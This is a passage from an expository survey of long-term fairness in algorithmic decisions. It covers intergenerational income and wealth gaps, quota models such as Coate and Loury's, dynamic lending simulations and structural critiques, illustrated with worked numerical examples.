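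Parents' education, wealth and marital status explained little of the difference that remained. Neighbourhood did not explain it either, because in 99% of census tracts Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys whose parents had the same income. The tracts with small gaps tended to have little poverty, little racial bias among white residents and many Black fathers at home. Black boys who moved to such places earlier in childhood did better, but fewer than 5% of Black children grew up in such tracts. Black and white women from families with equal incomes had similar wages and employment rates, so any explanation has to account for why the gap is among men.

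A steady state is projected from one generation's experience, and the constants can change. *Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024) compared Americans born in 1978 with those born in 1992. It found that the Black–white earnings gap among children from low-income families had shrunk by 30%, and traced the change to employment among parents in the communities where the children grew up. Part of the narrowing came from white children in poor families earning less than their predecessors, which would count as progress if we only compared the two groups.

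The estimates also come from comparing families with different incomes while incomes in the rest of their group stayed the same. Reardon and colleagues found that a Black family at rank 50 in 1990 often lived among poorer neighbours than a white family with the same income. If every Black family's income rose at once, neighbourhoods and schools might change too, and this might change the constant by an amount that the rank model can't estimate.

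### Wealth since 1860

Wealth carries over from year to year much more fully than income does from parent to child, so differences in starting wealth matter for longer. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates the ratio of white to Black wealth per person since 1860 from censuses, Southern tax reports and household surveys. The ratio was nearly 60 to 1 on the eve of the Civil War, when almost 4 million of the country's 4.4 million Black people were enslaved. It fell to 23 to 1 by 1870, 10 to 1 by 1920 and 7 to 1 by the 1950s, and is now about 6 to 1.

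To find out how much of this the starting point could explain, the researchers used a simple rule:

next year's wealth = (1 + *q*) × (this year's wealth + *s* × income),

where *s* is the share of income that people save and *q* is the rate at which their assets gain value. They began with each group's actual wealth and income in 1870, let incomes grow at their actual average rates, and gave both groups the same *s* (5%) and *q* (1%).

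The ratio would have fallen quickly at first. White wealth in 1870 was 6.6 times white annual income, while Black wealth was about equal to Black annual income. Saving 5% of income would therefore have added about 5% a year to Black wealth and less than 1% to white wealth. This advantage would have shrunk as Black wealth grew. The simulated ratio reaches 3 to 1 in 2020 and is still 1.4 to 1 in 2200, although incomes are equal by then.

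Derenoncourt and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 to 1 wealth ratio mainly to the difference in initial wealth. But white incomes in this simulation start at 3.6 times Black incomes and remain higher in 2020. When the researchers started with the narrower income gap of 2020 instead, the wealth ratio fell to 1.8 to 1. If incomes had been equal from 1870 and grown by 2% a year, the same rule would give a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 in 2020. Starting wealth alone can keep a wealth gap open for 150 years, but that gap would be much smaller than the current one in the United States.

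The actual ratio fell more slowly than in the simulation with equal rates. This difference would arise if Black Americans had on average saved 1.3 percentage points less of their income and gained 0.2 points less on their assets each year. Derenoncourt and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons are lower incomes, the destruction and seizure of Black property, exclusion from banks, and segregated housing.

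Since the 1980s the gap has widened again, largely because the two groups own different things. Between 1983 and 2019, housing made up 58% of Black households' assets and 39% of white households', while stocks made up 9% and 18%. One simulation held the 1983 portfolios fixed and gave Black and white owners the same return on each kind of asset. Under those assumptions, gains in house prices alone would have lowered the white-to-Black wealth ratio to 5.2 by 2019, and gains in share prices alone would have raised it to 8.

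These differences would also reopen the gap if a transfer closed it. Suppose two groups each have an average wealth of $400,000 after a transfer, but their average incomes stay at $60,000 and $30,000 (invented amounts). The higher-income group saves 5% of its income and gains 1% a year on its wealth. The other saves 3.7% and gains 0.8%, which matches the estimated differences. After 50 years, the ratio of their wealth would be about 1.3 to 1. If both groups saved and gained at the higher rates, it would still be about 1.1 to 1 because of the difference in income.

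Derenoncourt and colleagues expect a transfer to have only a temporary effect unless saving and capital gains also change. But they calculate that equal saving and capital gains without a transfer would take more than 200 years to close the gap, so they see the two kinds of policy as complementary. As an example of inequality returning after a large shock, they cite the richest slaveholding families in the South, who lost much of their wealth through emancipation but regained their position within a generation, partly through marriage and social connections.

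### How a quota can change the incentive to learn

The income and wealth models leave out how people respond to a policy. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modeled workers who decide whether to acquire a skill based on how much it would improve their chance of promotion. They asked whether a quota could permanently end employers' negative stereotype that members of one group are less likely to have the skill.

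Every worker in the model wants the better of two jobs, but only those who have acquired a particular skill can do it well. The cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the workers in each group, so the groups start out identical. Employers can see a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has the skill. The numbers below are one version of the paper's example.

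| | Passes | Unclear result | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with the skill | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Worker without the skill | 0% | 20% | 80% |

An employer gains 2 by promoting a worker with the skill and loses 3 by promoting one without it. Promoting workers with unclear results is therefore worthwhile only if at least half of their group has the skill. The better job is worth 0.7 to any worker, so a worker will acquire the skill if it costs less than 0.7 times the resulting increase in the chance of promotion.

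Suppose employers think that fewer than half of group B have the skill, and more than half of group W.

1. Employers promote members of group B only if they pass. Acquiring the skill raises a worker's chance from 0 to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% of the group acquire it.
2. Employers also promote members of group W with unclear results. Acquiring the skill raises a worker's chance from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% acquire it.
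3. Employers look at their workers and find that they were right about both groups.

Employers end up promoting 34% of group B and 65% of group W. The groups differ only because employers expect them to. No single employer can change this by being more generous, because workers choose whether to learn the skill before they know whom they will work for.

Now the government requires equal promotion rates. If group B is only 2% of the workforce, employers lose least by promoting more of its members and keeping group W's promotion rate the same. Promoting everyone in group B who passes or gets an unclear result brings the group's rate to 59%, which is still too low, so employers also promote about 14% of those who fail.

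This weakens the incentive to learn the skill. A member of group B without it now has a 31% chance of promotion, so acquiring it is worth only 0.48, and slightly fewer people do. To keep meeting the quota, employers have to promote more of those who fail, which weakens the incentive further.

| | Group B with the skill | Group B promoted | Group W with the skill | Group W promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
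| Before the quota | 49% | 34% | 56% | 65% |
| Under the quota, once it has settled | 44% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| After the quota ends, once it has settled | 49% | 34% | 56% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call the middle row a patronising equilibrium. Demographic parity holds exactly, but the difference in skill has grown from 7 points to 12. Employers still believe, correctly, that fewer than half of group B have the skill, so as soon as the quota ends they go back to promoting only those who pass.

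With slightly different numbers, the quota succeeds. Suppose the better job is worth 0.6, and an employer gains 4 from a good promotion and loses 5 from a bad one. Before the quota, 42% of group B and 48% of group W have the skill, and employers promote workers with unclear results if they think at least 45.5% of the workers' group has it. The quota again leads employers to promote some who fail, but the incentive to learn is still stronger than when only those who passed could get the job. The share of group B with the skill rises each round and exceeds 45.5% in the sixth. If the quota ends then, employers will keep promoting members of group B with unclear results, and the group will catch up with group W. If it ends after the fifth round, the share will fall back to 42%.

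Coate and Loury admit that it is hard to explain intuitively when a quota will work. As a rough rule, they suggest that it will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about skill, or if the average worker would find the skill a poor investment even with the strongest incentive. The average cost of acquiring the skill is 0.5 in both examples, while the strongest incentive is worth 0.56 in the one where the quota fails and 0.48 in the one where it works.

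They argue that both results are plausible, not that quotas usually fail. Evidence from actual quotas is needed to show which result is more common. The model also holds wages fixed and assumes that employers discriminate only because of their beliefs about workers' skill. If some employers dislike promoting members of group B, regulators may have to keep the quota until those employers change their attitudes, however skilled the workers are.

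The paper also considers groups that start out differently, perhaps because one had worse schools and finds the skill harder to acquire. A modest preference for that group will then put more of its members in good jobs, but it can also widen the skill gap. Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than pressuring employers, because it would strengthen the incentive to learn. Requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would also work in the model, but regulators rarely see everything an employer knows about a candidate.

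### Parity at the point of entry

A temporary rule can have a lasting effect if it applies at an earlier stage. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, divide the labour market in two. Workers first enter a temporary market, where firms must hire from both groups at equal rates, and then move to a permanent market, where firms are free to hire the best performers. Each worker's record also affects their group's reputation, which affects the next workers' prospects and therefore how much they invest in their skills.

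Hu and Chen show that a parity rule in the temporary market can raise the disadvantaged group's reputation until the rule is no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues cite this result as an example of how a specific model of one market can support firm long-term conclusions. In a companion paper, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), Hu and Chen add that the unequal outcome may be permanent unless someone intervenes on the group's behalf. The outcome is also wasteful, since a different arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

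Hu and Chen's result probably differs from the patronising equilibrium because their quota guarantees a share of entry places, and workers still have to perform well to get a permanent job. In Coate and Loury's model, the quota guarantees a share of the good jobs themselves, so a worker can get one without the skill. A law firm that recruited equal numbers of women and men as trainees but promoted on performance would resemble Hu and Chen's model.

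The rule would be less effective if permanent employers disregarded the records of people who had entered under it. If the disadvantaged group has fewer resources to invest because of its poor reputation, improving that reputation solves the problem. But if the cause lies outside the labour market, as with the constants in the income model, equal reputations may not last.

### Gaps that begin by chance

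In all these models, the groups differ from the start, even if only in what employers expect of them. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* whether a fair selection process could produce a gap between groups that start out identical.

In the paper's model, each generation consists of "high" and "low" types, and a college has places for a fixed share of the population. It admits high types first and gives any remaining places to low types, admitting each type at the same rate in both groups. In one example, the college has places for 30% of people, and 90% of those who attend are high types in the next generation. Rejected high types are much less likely to remain high types, and rejected low types stay low.

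On average, the groups converge from any starting point. In the example, both settle at 0.3 × 0.9, or 27% high types. How long this takes depends on how much college helps. Near that level, the gap halves in about five generations. If 99% of those who attended became high types, halving the gap would take nearly fifty generations, because those who already had places would almost never lose them, leaving few for anyone else.

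Parity does not last in this model, however, because chance keeps opening new gaps. With ten people in each group and college places for a tenth of them, chance alone typically left nearly all the high types in one group at some point over 100 generations. Larger groups drifted apart much less. Pokharel and colleagues therefore think chance matters more for promotions in a firm or a prestigious fellowship than for university admissions. These gaps open and close without favouring either group in the long run.

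The gap between the groups can become permanent if whichever group has more high types passes on a slight advantage to its members who miss out on college, perhaps through contacts who help them find work. This version assumes that rejected high types have no chance of remaining high types without that advantage. With the figures above, an advantage of three percentage points leads to about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. At 15 points or more, the trailing group eventually has no high types and no college places, even though the college has always treated applicants of the same type alike.

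This result depends on the model giving a group that leads by one person the same boost as a group that leads by a thousand, so even the smallest lead tends to grow. If the boost were proportional to the lead, parity could survive, because with the same figures small leads would still fade as long as the boost was less than about a fifth of the lead. Contacts and reputation probably build up gradually, so permanent gaps may be less inevitable than they are in the model. Pokharel and colleagues also tested a richer simulation with continuous ability scores. A small advantage again produced a lasting gap, but this simulation also gave the whole boost to whichever group was ahead. Adding college places reduced the gap without removing it.

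### What decides whether parity lasts?

Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied a more general form of this question in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020). In their model, a decision-maker sees imperfect evidence of who is qualified, and each decision affects who will be qualified in the next round. They found that imposing a criterion such as demographic parity or equal true positive rates in every round can reduce or increase long-run inequality, depending on what drives changes in qualification and whether the evidence looks different in each group.

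A small example with invented numbers shows why the first of these matters. Suppose acceptance helps people become qualified, so that 70% of those accepted are qualified in the next round, compared with 30% of those refused. Raising a group's acceptance rate from 30% to 50% then raises its qualified share from 42% to 50%. Now suppose acceptance makes people complacent, so that only 40% of those accepted are qualified in the next round, compared with 60% of those refused. The same increase in acceptance then lowers the qualified share from 54% to 50%. College helps people in Pokharel and colleagues' model, while the quota in Coate and Loury's first example reduces the benefit of having the skill.

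Even when acceptance helps, parity may not last if the groups still differ in other ways. Black and white children whose parents have equal incomes grow up to have unequal incomes, and two groups with equal wealth will become unequal if one earns more. Parity lasts only if the policy changes those conditions or if the groups' earlier results were the gap's only cause. The second condition holds in Hu and Chen's model and in the version of Coate and Loury's where the policy succeeds, but even there the policy has to continue until employers' beliefs have changed enough to sustain parity.

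An official cannot tell from promotion rates when that point has arrived, because the quota itself makes the rates equal. The share of workers with the skill would be more informative. In the example where the quota fails, that share falls from 49% to 48% in the first round and keeps falling, while in the example where it succeeds, the share rises from 42% to 43% and keeps rising. Changes this small would be hard to detect in one firm, but an official with several years of results from many firms could see which way the share was moving before deciding whether to end the quota.

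## How can a fairness framework model change over time?

The models of lending, income and promotion described so far look very different, but they have the same parts. As Creager (2019) observed, papers on this subject usually propose a model of how one domain changes, show that some ordinary policy causes unfairness over time, and then offer a fairer policy. Building such a model takes four choices:

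1. The state is what the model records about each group at a given time, such as its average credit score.
2. The decision rule says who gets a loan, a job or a place.
3. The transition rule says how the present state and the decisions produce the next state.
4. The objective is what the decision-maker pursues over all the rounds, such as profit, a small gap between the groups, or a mixture.

Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and decision, plus chance. With *s* for the state and *d* for the decision, a simple version is

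*s*(next) = *f*(*s*, *d*),

and the decision-maker tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

Σ *γ*ᵗ × (profit in round *t* − *λ* × gap in round *t*).

The number *γ* is a little below 1, so later rounds count for less. The number *λ* sets how much profit the decision-maker will give up to reduce the gap, which can be in decisions, errors or downstream outcomes.

Nozick would object to the Markov assumption because the model leaves out how a group reached its present position unless the researcher includes that history in the state.

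### Equal places, equal results or equal gains

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, with 60 skilled workers in the first and 30 in the second. An apprenticeship scheme offers 100 places in each round. During a round, half of the skilled workers retire and half of the apprentices qualify. A technical school in the first group's district trains another 10 workers, all from that group. For each group,

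next number of skilled workers = ½ × present number + ½ × apprentices + school leavers.

The scheme could aim for equal places in every round (demographic parity), equal numbers of skilled workers in the end, or equal gains in both groups.

| Objective | Places for the first and second groups | Gap after one round | Gap after two rounds | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal places in every round | 50 and 50 | 25 | 22.5 | 70 and 50 |
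| Equal numbers in the end | 40 and 60 | 15 | 7.5 | 60 and 60 |
| Equal gains | 55 and 45 | 30 | 30 | 75 and 45 |

All three policies eventually give the town 120 skilled workers. Equal places reduce the gap from 30 to 20 but no further, because the school takes only the first group. Equal numbers require unequal places for as long as that continues, and a return to 50 places each would bring back the gap of 20. Equal gains preserve the original gap of 30, but the scheme has to favour the better-off group to stop the gap from narrowing.

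A policy that aims for long-term fairness can treat groups very unequally along the way. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes simulations of such policies for lending, starting from real credit scores. The two groups ended up with similar chances of getting a loan and of repaying it, but these chances differed widely between the groups during the first 20 steps. The paper warns that this could damage public trust in a policy.

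Equal true positive rates in every round need not produce equal rates overall, as Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), an early argument for using simulation. They simulated many rounds of lending with the same kind of model that Liu and colleagues had used to study one. Srinivasan (2020) describes their software and this finding in *ML-fairness-gym*.

For example, suppose a lender approves 50% of the good borrowers in each group in the first year and 80% in the second. Group A has 80 good borrowers applying in the first year and 20 in the second, while Group B has 20 and then 80. Over the two years, the lender approves 56 of the 100 good borrowers in Group A and 74 of the 100 in Group B. The lender passed the fairness test each year, but most of Group A's good borrowers applied when loans were harder to get.

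Fairness may also have no final state to aim for. Pokharel and colleagues, who showed how chance can separate two identical groups, reject the usual view that it does and conclude that unfairness will always reappear. In their model, a regulator would have to keep checking for new gaps even after closing the first one.

### Separating the effect of a loan from everything else

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) aim for qualification gain parity, which holds if members of both groups can expect the same total improvement in their qualifications under a policy. They also split any difference in gains into three parts by comparing the actual policy with two hypothetical ones. Under the first, nobody ever gets a loan. Under the second, people's scores follow the same path as under the actual policy, but each round counts only the gain they would have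 made in that round without a loan.

In an invented example, scores above 600 rise by 5 points a round without any loan, perhaps because people with good scores get cheaper contracts and find it easier to pay their bills. Lower scores stay the same. One person starts at 610 and another at 590. Each gets a loan in the first of two rounds, and the loan adds 20 points on average.

| Source of the gain | Person starting at 610 | Person starting at 590 | Difference |
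|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the loan | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Delayed effect of the loan | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| What would have happened without loans | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The loan has a delayed effect because it raises the second person's score above 600, where scores rise without further help. The lender has treated the two people alike, but the first still gains 5 points more.

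Lear and Zhang tested their method in three simulated lending markets, using the environment D'Amour and colleagues developed and repayment data from two lending datasets. Their method produced smaller differences in gains than the three comparison methods. As the simulated lender learned, the direct part of the difference changed much more than the delayed part. This is unsurprising, since a lender chooses its loans but has less influence over what happens to borrowers later.

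Lear and Zhang call the third part "spurious" because the lender's policy does not cause it. It may be the most important part for someone interested in structural injustice, because it covers everything that would make the groups diverge even without the lender, including wages, rents and schools. A lender can offset this part with larger direct gains for the other group, but no lending policy can change it.

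Lear and Zhang's basic measure also ignores where the groups start, which is why equal gains left the gap at 30 in the apprenticeship example. They offer a second version that counts the initial difference as if it were an earlier gain. The second group in the example would then have to gain 30 more workers than the first, which gives the same result as aiming for equal final numbers. To estimate the initial difference, they ask what qualifications the same person would have had as a member of the other group, so the objection to causal criteria also applies to this version.

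### When is a loss now worth it later?

A lender that helps a disadvantaged group may lose money at first and earn it back later. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compare the cost over one round with the cost over many. A policy counts as fair in their model if the difference between the groups' average scores afterwards is below a set limit. They define the price of fairness as

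1 − (profit of the best fair policy ÷ profit of the best policy),

taking the worst case. In a single round, this price can come close to 1 as the limit approaches zero, so the lender may have to give up almost all of its profit. This can happen even if the groups' scores are almost identical at the start.

Over many rounds of lending, fairness can cost the lender close to nothing. This is because some borrowers, whom Jabbari and Wang call investment candidates, would lose the lender money at first but would raise their scores on average if they got a loan. In Liu and colleagues' model, for example, a borrower with a 75% chance of repaying gains about 19 points on average from a loan. If the lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, it loses 0.25 units on average on each loan to this borrower. Suppose the borrower's chance of repaying rises to 90% after four loans.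 By then the lender has lost one unit on average, but it earns an average of 0.5 units on each further loan and recovers its losses after two more.

This calculation uses averages, and one in four of these borrowers will default on the first loan. Jabbari and Wang treat this as the main difficulty and offer two solutions. In the first, the lender selects only people who have succeeded so far. The guarantee then holds only if defaults are very rare. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the first group has a 10-point advantage, the chance of default must be well below 10% for everyone the lender might select, which excludes the borrower in the example. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the gap will shrink by at least half of the first group's advantage.

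The second solution nearly closes the gap, but the lender has to observe many loans to each borrower before it updates the score. For 100 rounds, with scores that rise or fall by two points, the formula requires more than 90 loans per update. No mortgage lender could do this, although a company that offers small weekly advances might.

The gap closes in both versions because the score has a maximum. Everyone who keeps repaying reaches the top, and the first group can't move any further ahead. A maximum makes sense for a credit score, but wealth has none, so two groups could have the same top score while one became far richer. Both versions also leave out people whose loans are likely to lower their scores and lose the lender money. The lender never selects them, and the theorems assume that they are not the reason for the gap.

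Jabbari and Wang's simulation suggests that the approach can work even when not all the conditions of their first theorem are met. They simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with the chance of success rising steadily with the score. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found a similar effect after only one round. They asked when a fairer policy makes the lender or the borrowers better off than a less fair one would, without making either worse off, once lending decisions have changed people's scores. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It breaks even on a borrower with a five-in-six chance of repaying, or about 83%. If that borrower repays, and their chance of repaying the next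 loan rises to 90%, the lender can expect to earn 0.4 units on that loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Lending at the break-even point therefore adds about 0.33 units of expected profit in the next round, while refusing adds none. Over two rounds, the lender would profit from approving anyone with more than about a 78% chance of repaying.

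Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 loan applicants using American credit scores from 2003. The lender gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1, with the rest of the weight on its own losses. When fairness meant reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group, and repaying a loan added 75 points to an applicant's score, any weight below about 0.19 produced a policy that could be replaced by a fairer one that was better for one side and no worse for the other. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same.

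The result was different when fairness meant reducing the difference between refusal rates. The lender could then satisfy the criterion partly by refusing more white applicants, and it raised their cutoff from about 600 to 700. White applicants were the large majority, and the lender's losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. Outcome criteria can therefore have different effects depending on whether they reward improving one group's outcomes or worsening the other's.

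Valdrighi and colleagues also show how a lender can seem to improve by harming borrowers. If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 45% chance of repaying, it makes 45 errors, because 45 would have repaid. If it lends to them instead and 55 default, the defaulters' scores fall, and perhaps only 10% of them would repay another loan. Next time the lender refuses those 55, which is an error in about 5 or 6 cases, and lends to the other 45, of whom about 25 default. It now makes about 30 errors instead of 45, because its earlier loans damaged the credit of people it can now correctly refuse. The researchers found this effect in the credit data under the extreme assumption that scores never rise. It disappeared when they measured the lender's profits and losses on loans instead of its accuracy.

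### Equal wealth or equal approval?

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between kinds of outcome. Its simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on American income data, who can apply for loans repeatedly. Borrowers become wealthier if they repay. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received loans, and a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying.

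The lender learns from experience whom to approve. Palit and colleagues gave it seven objectives. One was profit alone, and the other six combined profit with one of three goals for either wealth or true positive rates: reducing the gap between men and women, helping whichever group was doing worse, or raising the total. The table shows average results over ten runs of a learning method that accounts for how the lender's decisions affect who applies.

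| What the lender pursues besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth for each unit women gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| A smaller gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| A higher true positive rate for the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Higher true positive rates in total | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| A smaller gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
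| More wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| More wealth in total | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

When the lender pursued a smaller wealth gap, it almost eliminated the gap and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. Pursuing a smaller gap in true positive rates achieved very little, though it also cost the lender very little. The lender met that criterion early and then behaved much as if it cared only about profit. But men started out wealthier and applied more often, and by the end they had made four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person.

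Equal true positive rates could not prevent this, because the rates are calculated only from people who apply. Under the three objectives that used these rates, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. When the lender aimed for a smaller gap in the rates, the share of women who got a loan in each period eventually fell to 1.8%. When it aimed for a smaller gap in wealth, nearly everyone got a loan at some point. In Eutopia, a lender did long-term harm to the disadvantaged group whether it equalised true positive rates or maximised profit, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had found this harm only when the lender equalised the rates.

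The most equal result came from a lender that compared the two groups' average wealth and kept reducing the difference, which is evidence for an outcome-based criterion. But wealth is a downstream outcome, and the lender had to keep measuring it even after passing the test, because men's more frequent applications kept reopening the gap.

However, the simulation favours this conclusion because borrowers who default lose nothing, so a lender can lend widely without hurting anyone but itself. In Liu and colleagues' model, lending this widely would lower many borrowers' scores. The final figures also imply that men and women started with fairly similar average wealth, since their wealth grew at almost the same rate and ended only 47 units apart. The successful policy therefore seems to have done more to prevent a gap than to close an existing one.

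Measuring wealth was also not enough by itself. When the lender pursued more wealth for the poorer group or more wealth in total, women's wealth grew seven to ten times as much as men's, and the final gap was larger than when it pursued profit alone. Both objectives did better when they used true positive rates instead of wealth, although those results varied greatly between runs. An ordinary learning method, which ignored how its decisions affected who applied, usually approved nearly everyone by the end and left a gap of more than 3,000.

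### How far can we trust the models?

The transition rule is the hardest part of the recipe to get right, and a regulator using different rules would reach different conclusions about the same person. Under Liu and colleagues' figures, an applicant with an even chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average from a loan. In their basic model a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, so the loan does harm. Valdrighi and colleagues assume in their main simulation that a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, so the loan is the better option. In Eutopia, a default does the borrower no harm, so the loan can only help.

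*FairSense* describes simulation as a kind of "what-if" analysis, which is only as good as its model of the environment. Its models take their rules from earlier studies, which helps, but a rule that several papers share may still be wrong. Jabbari and Wang, and Valdrighi and colleagues, adapted their models from Liu and colleagues, so agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

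Better data would help but is difficult to get. Palit and colleagues point out that existing credit datasets come from a single approval rule, so they can't show how people respond when the rule changes. They consider it unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations to test several rules on real applicants, because researchers would expect some of those rules to fail.

Someone also has to choose what to measure and for how long. In the example with the 75% borrower, the lender loses money for four rounds and recovers it in the sixth. A five-round study would therefore show that helping this borrower costs the lender money, while a ten-round study would show that it is profitable. Jabbari and Wang measure credit scores, Palit and colleagues measure wealth, and Valdrighi and colleagues mostly measure refusals. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and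 we can't learn from the mathematics which matters most to the people concerned.

Most of these models also have only one decision-maker. In 2020, Jessica Dai, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton simulated a job market in which some employers followed a version of demographic parity and others did not. They found that if half of the employers complied, the disadvantaged group could get much less than half of the benefit of full compliance. Compliance was also hard to detect by looking at a single firm. Suppose a firm that complies is known for it and attracts 80 disadvantaged applicants and 20 others, while a firm that does not comply attracts 20 disadvantaged applicants and 80 others. If each firm hires 10% of each group, an auditor will find parity at both. But the first firm hires four times as many disadvantaged people as the second, and the two groups mostly work at different firms.

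### Judging the whole path

Because of difficulties like these, the political theorist Jon Elster argues that nobody can predict a policy's results well enough to justify it by them. People can also choose a causal model because it supports a policy they already favour. He would therefore judge the decision procedure, remove known sources of bad decisions such as prejudice, and then accept most of the results.

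Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, agree with much of Elster's diagnosis but not with his remedy. Even a careful procedure sometimes goes badly wrong, and we can notice this only by looking at its results. To decide which habits of thought count as biases, we also need some idea of what a good decision is. They propose judging a policy by the whole series of changes it sets in motion, and discuss three things to look for.

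Policies that lead to the same final state can differ in how quickly they close the gap between groups. The apprenticeship scheme could close it in a single round by giving the first group 25 places and the second 75. Each group would then have 52.5 skilled workers, and both would rise to 60 with 40 and 60 places in later rounds. The slower policy gives 40 and 60 places from the start and also brings both groups to 60, but it never reduces the number of skilled workers in the first group. The two policies would rank equally under a criterion based only on the final state, although people in the second group who need work now have a good reason to prefer the faster one.

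Timing also matters because people can learn from a policy and change it. Fazelpour and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial, in which some patients may be worse off for a while so that doctors can treat later patients better. A policy that does slightly worse this year may be worth choosing if it shows how borrowers respond. But the people who are worse off in the meantime are often not the ones who benefit later.

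The second is robustness, meaning that a policy still works if some of its assumptions are wrong. If only 40% of apprentices qualified instead of half, the scheme with 40 and 60 places would end with a gap of 4 instead of 0, which is still much better than 30. Coate and Loury's quota is less robust, because fairly small changes in the value of a job or the cost of a bad promotion determine whether it succeeds. Fazelpour and colleagues think it can be right to prefer a policy that reliably gets close to the ideal over one that reaches it only if everything goes as planned.

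The third is who builds the model. Someone who wants only to avoid further harm may leave out schools and housing, while someone who wants to repair past injustice will need both. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend involving people with different aims and experience, because even a simple model can reveal a risk that others missed. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, and people with different aims may well rank the same paths differently. But a regulator who compares several models will at least know which disagreements affect the choice of policy.

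### Measuring and changing the setting

Most of these models describe people by their group and a score, and leave out where they live. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure the conditions people live in directly. They define a social determinant as a feature of the places, institutions or practices around people that directly influences them but does not belong to any one individual. Examples include a district's pollution, the quality of its schools and its distance from a hospital. Researchers already have indices for some of these, such as the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks American neighbourhoods by socio-economic disadvantage.

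Tang and colleagues studied about 54,000 breast-screening records from 2012 to 2022 from one American healthcare system. Among white women, the average age at first screening differed by more than three years between the least and most deprived areas, and the median by nearly five. The system had the same screening guideline everywhere. A comparison by race and sex could not have revealed the difference, because all of these patients were white women. Transport and access to care may explain it, but some of it could also come from an older population in the deprived areas or from screenings that took place before the records begin.

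They then simulated 10,000 screenings in a deprived area. With the area's existing pattern of first screenings, 1,367 screenings led to early detection of a cancer, compared with 1,461 (about 7% more) with the pattern from better-off areas. The simulation leaves out many causes of cancer, so the exact figure matters less than the method. The method estimates the benefit of changing how people in an area get care, without changing any individual's race or sex.

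Tang and colleagues also suggest a criterion called Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes between areas with different levels of deprivation and tracks the differences as conditions change. This criterion is also outcome-based, but it groups people by their circumstances, so it would show a problem that a minority quota can hide. If a college reserves places for minority students, majority students from a poor district compete for fewer places, although they went to the same bad schools as their minority neighbours. The quota would still look like a success if outcomes were compared only by race.

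Adding neighbourhoods makes a model more realistic but harder to build. Tang and colleagues point out that a rise in one person's income also slightly changes the neighbourhood for everyone else, while standard causal methods assume that treating one person does not affect another. A lender that makes a few loans can probably ignore this effect, but a programme that finances half the houses in a district has to account for it because the programme will change prices, schools and who moves in.

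Measuring the setting is useful mainly if someone can change it. Green criticises "formal algorithmic fairness" for examining only the inputs and outputs of one decision. His main case is the American use of risk scores to help decide which defendants to jail before trial. He would also change the social conditions that make the groups' scores differ and reduce the harm that follows from a high score.

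A court that looked only for a fairer cutoff would miss another way to reduce the harm from unequal errors, which is to change what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a score wrongly flags 40 of every 100 harmless defendants in one group and 20 of every 100 in another, and each person wrongly flagged spends 30 days in jail. The first group loses 1,200 days and the second loses 600. If the court instead sent most of these people home with a reminder of their trial date, and a wrong flag led to an average of 2 days in jail, the groups would lose 80 and 40 days. The false positive rates would not change, and the first group would still lose twice as many days, but the difference would fall from 600 days to 40.

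Green adds new actions to the recipe and changes its transition rule, which most of the other studies treat as fixed. The apprenticeship scheme closed the gap only by giving the second group more places in every round. If the technical school instead trained five workers from each group, giving each group 50 apprenticeships would also lead to 60 skilled workers in both. The scheme could then treat the groups equally from the first round. The people who run the apprenticeships probably can't change whom the school trains, so whoever funds the school would have to.

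## What happened when parity or structural change was tried?

The models of quotas and lending can give opposite results depending on assumptions that are hard to check in advance. Several governments have tried such policies, and economists have followed the results, in some cases for decades. Some of the policies required that one group hold a larger share of posts. Others moved people to new surroundings or tried to identify individuals who needed help.

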